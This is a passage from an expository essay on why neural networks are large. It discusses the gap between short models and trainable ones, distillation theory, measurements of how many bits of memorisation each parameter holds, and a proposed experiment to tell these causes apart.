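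The trained entries started at 6,080 parameters, and their record had already fallen by a factor of almost 100. Their remaining difference from the hand-set entries reflects only how far training methods have come. The contest also counts distinct numbers instead of bits, and one of the hand-set entries needs 64-bit numbers. A parameter gap requires a class of many possible rules, and addition is a single rule. By the measure of Garg and colleagues, it needs no parameters, because a learner can output the same fixed program whatever the data are.

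Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found a similar failure with a training objective designed to favour short models. The objective is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. To compute the parity of a whole sequence, they built a transformer by hand that took about 870 bits and also worked on sequences longer than those in training. Training on the same objective from random weights gave a model of about 2.8 million bits that was perfect on the training data but right on only 60% of the longer sequences.

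The hand-built network scores far better on the objective, so the problem is that the optimiser did not find the minimum, rather than the objective itself. Shaw and colleagues found a probable cause in a smaller network. The method saves bits by grouping weights around a few shared values, and these groups collapsed into one during training.

An older experiment shows that training a large network can help find a small one. In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), a small network labelled the data, and the student networks trained on it had eight times as many neurons in each hidden layer. Reducing the trained students recovered the original network with one or two extra neurons and an error below 10^(−10) in the reported cases. None of ten attempts to train a network of the original size directly brought the error below 0.01.

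In all three cases, finding the small network takes more resources than storing it, as the theory would suggest. But the difficulty comes from a particular search method. The reduction in *Expand-and-Cluster* is a fast algorithm that outputs the small network, so finding small networks of this kind is not hard for every efficient learner. The closest theoretical counterpart is the hardness of learning a three-term formula when the output must also be a three-term formula. Servedio calls such hardness results representation-dependent, and training a network of a fixed small shape restricts the answer in the same way.

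### When a large model makes a small one easy to find

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines distillation by analogy with PAC learning. The distiller receives random inputs from an unknown distribution. It also receives a complete trained model f, such as a network with all its weights, whereas an ordinary learner would see only f's labels for those inputs. The distiller must output a model from a chosen simpler class that agrees with f up to the usual tolerances ε and δ.

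If distillation to any desired accuracy is possible with unlimited computing time, then on the order of (1/ε) · log(1/δ) inputs are enough for error ε and failure probability δ, however large the two classes are. For 1% error and a 1% risk of failure, this is a few hundred inputs, up to a constant factor. The inputs need no labels, because the distiller can compute them from f.

Computing time can fall too. Suppose a trained network computes a junta on 10 of a million input bits. The obvious search through random examples would take far too long, but a distiller can choose its own inputs:

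1. Try inputs until two of them, x and x′, get different labels.
2. Replace half of the bits in which x differs from x′ by those of x′, and check whether the label changes. This shows which half contains a bit that matters.
3. Repeat on that half. After about 20 evaluations, a single relevant bit remains.

For a junta on k of d bits, finding the relevant bits and the table of labels takes on the order of k·log d + 2^k·log(1/δ) evaluations. With the ten bits here, that is about 5,000, ignoring constants. Someone still has to train the network first, which takes as much computation as learning the junta normally does. Boix-Adserà calls this pattern "learn first, distill later".

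For decision trees, the problem is still NP-hard if the distiller can only evaluate the network on inputs it chooses. Boix-Adserà therefore lets the distiller read the neurons' outputs as well, and assumes that every partial path through the tree, such as "bit 4 is 1 and bit 9 is 0", equals a weighted sum of those outputs with weights that are not too large. The distiller starts with the empty path, extends it one condition at a time, and keeps only the paths that such a sum fits well. A network can represent only a limited number of paths this way, so the list stays short. The distiller then assembles the best tree from the list.

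For uniformly random inputs, this takes polynomial time. Boix-Adserà tested it on networks trained to imitate random trees over 100 bits. For trees of depth 5, the most thorough search tried about 540,000 paths, or 0.02% of those possible. For each of five trees, the recovered tree agreed with the network on at least 97% of inputs.

The small model also needs a suitable form. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends the theory to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by repeating a simple local step. A small decision tree may describe each step but not the whole computation. Distillation into a model that repeats a small tree is tractable if the tree is shallow and the number of repetitions and the size of the input graph are fixed. The paper conjectures that, in general, the computation required grows exponentially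 with the number of points in the graph.

A large model thus makes a small one easy to find if it supplies labels that the data don't determine, or if its neurons hold intermediate steps of the short rule. The learned string of the pseudorandom inner product meets neither condition, because its labels give the learner no new information and the string doesn't show how the generator made it from the seed.

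The list of clauses that an efficient learner outputs for three-term formulas is another example. If an efficient procedure could always turn such a list into a three-term formula that fits the data, running it after the clause method would give an efficient proper learner, which Pitt and Valiant's theorem makes very unlikely. Boix-Adserà leaves open which other pairs of model classes resist distillation.

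### Other reasons for large networks

Networks may be so large because large ones are *easier to optimise*. The wide networks that found sparse parities from few examples support this explanation, as do lottery tickets and *Expand-and-Cluster*. On this view, the extra weights are unnecessary after training, and better training methods should make them unnecessary during training too. There is some evidence of this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites the "Densing Law", a trend in which language models' capability per weight doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion weights from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on common benchmarks. A gap that came from cryptographic hardness would not close in this way.

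Another explanation is that a large model may need its weights to store many unrelated facts. Li points out that storing a founding year takes about 9 bits even when only about 500 years are plausible, and that reasoning cannot replace those bits. Li put 1,400 questions of varying obscurity to 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Among models of the same size, newer ones gained 0.13 percentage points of accuracy a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the Densing Law predicts 1.29.

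The choice of questions accounts for some of this pattern. Li dropped every question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which biases the results towards a link between size and accuracy. The lack of improvement over time is harder to explain this way.

Experiments with random data measure storage more directly, since a model can predict random data only by memorising it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of transformers. In both studies, total storage grew about linearly with model size. Storing ten billion facts of 9 bits each would take 25 billion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter and about 115 billion at 0.78.

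Storage of this kind is not a parameter gap. If the facts are random, an unbounded learner needs as long a model as an efficient one, just as it does when the string P in the inner-product task is truly random. Li's measurements cannot rule out that a short seed generates the facts, because efficient training would fail to compress them then too, but nobody has a reason to think that founding years come from a seed.

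The remaining explanation is smoothness. By Bubeck and Sellke's law, fitting noisy labels smoothly takes extra parameters, though image classifiers follow the law only loosely. If the extra weights provide smoothness, compressed networks should keep their accuracy on ordinary inputs but lose some of it under adversarial attack. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary inputs, so their results do not test this prediction.

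### An experiment to tell the causes apart

These explanations can all be true of the same network, since a language model learns both skills and facts, but they make different predictions about what happens when the network has fewer parameters.

| Cause of large size | Train a small network directly | Train a large one, then shrink it | What reduces the size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier optimisation | fails | works | better training methods |
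| Storage | fails | fails | fewer facts |
| Smoothness | fails only under attack | fails only under attack | less noise in the labels |
| Limited computing time | fails | fails | enough time to search for the short rule |

Storage and limited computing time differ only in the last column. Telling them apart requires a task that is known to have a short rule. One could write 16,384 arbitrary yes-or-no questions and make two sets of answers, one by tossing coins and the other by running a pseudorandom generator on a secret seed. Efficient learners should need equally large networks for both sets. With a 20-bit seed, a search through about a million seeds finds a 20-bit model for the generated answers. A 40-bit seed takes a million times as long, and a 128-bit seed is out of reach. No amount of searching would help with the coin tosses. If the size of the smallest model that anyone can find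 for the generated answers depends on the time available for searching, limited computing time is the cause.

A third set of answers, generated by a simple rule such as the parity of a few bits of the question's number, would show what easier optimisation looks like. Large networks should learn this rule and then compress to a very small size. To test for smoothness, one would flip some of the labels and measure accuracy under adversarial attack before and after compression.

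Real data do not come with a known seed, so the same experiment on them is conclusive only if it finds a much smaller network that works as well, which shows that the large size was not necessary. If every attempt fails, there may be no smaller network, or there may be one that nobody can find in a reasonable time. The design of Shaw and colleagues distinguishes these cases when someone can build the small network by hand, as they did for parity, but nobody can do that for a language model.
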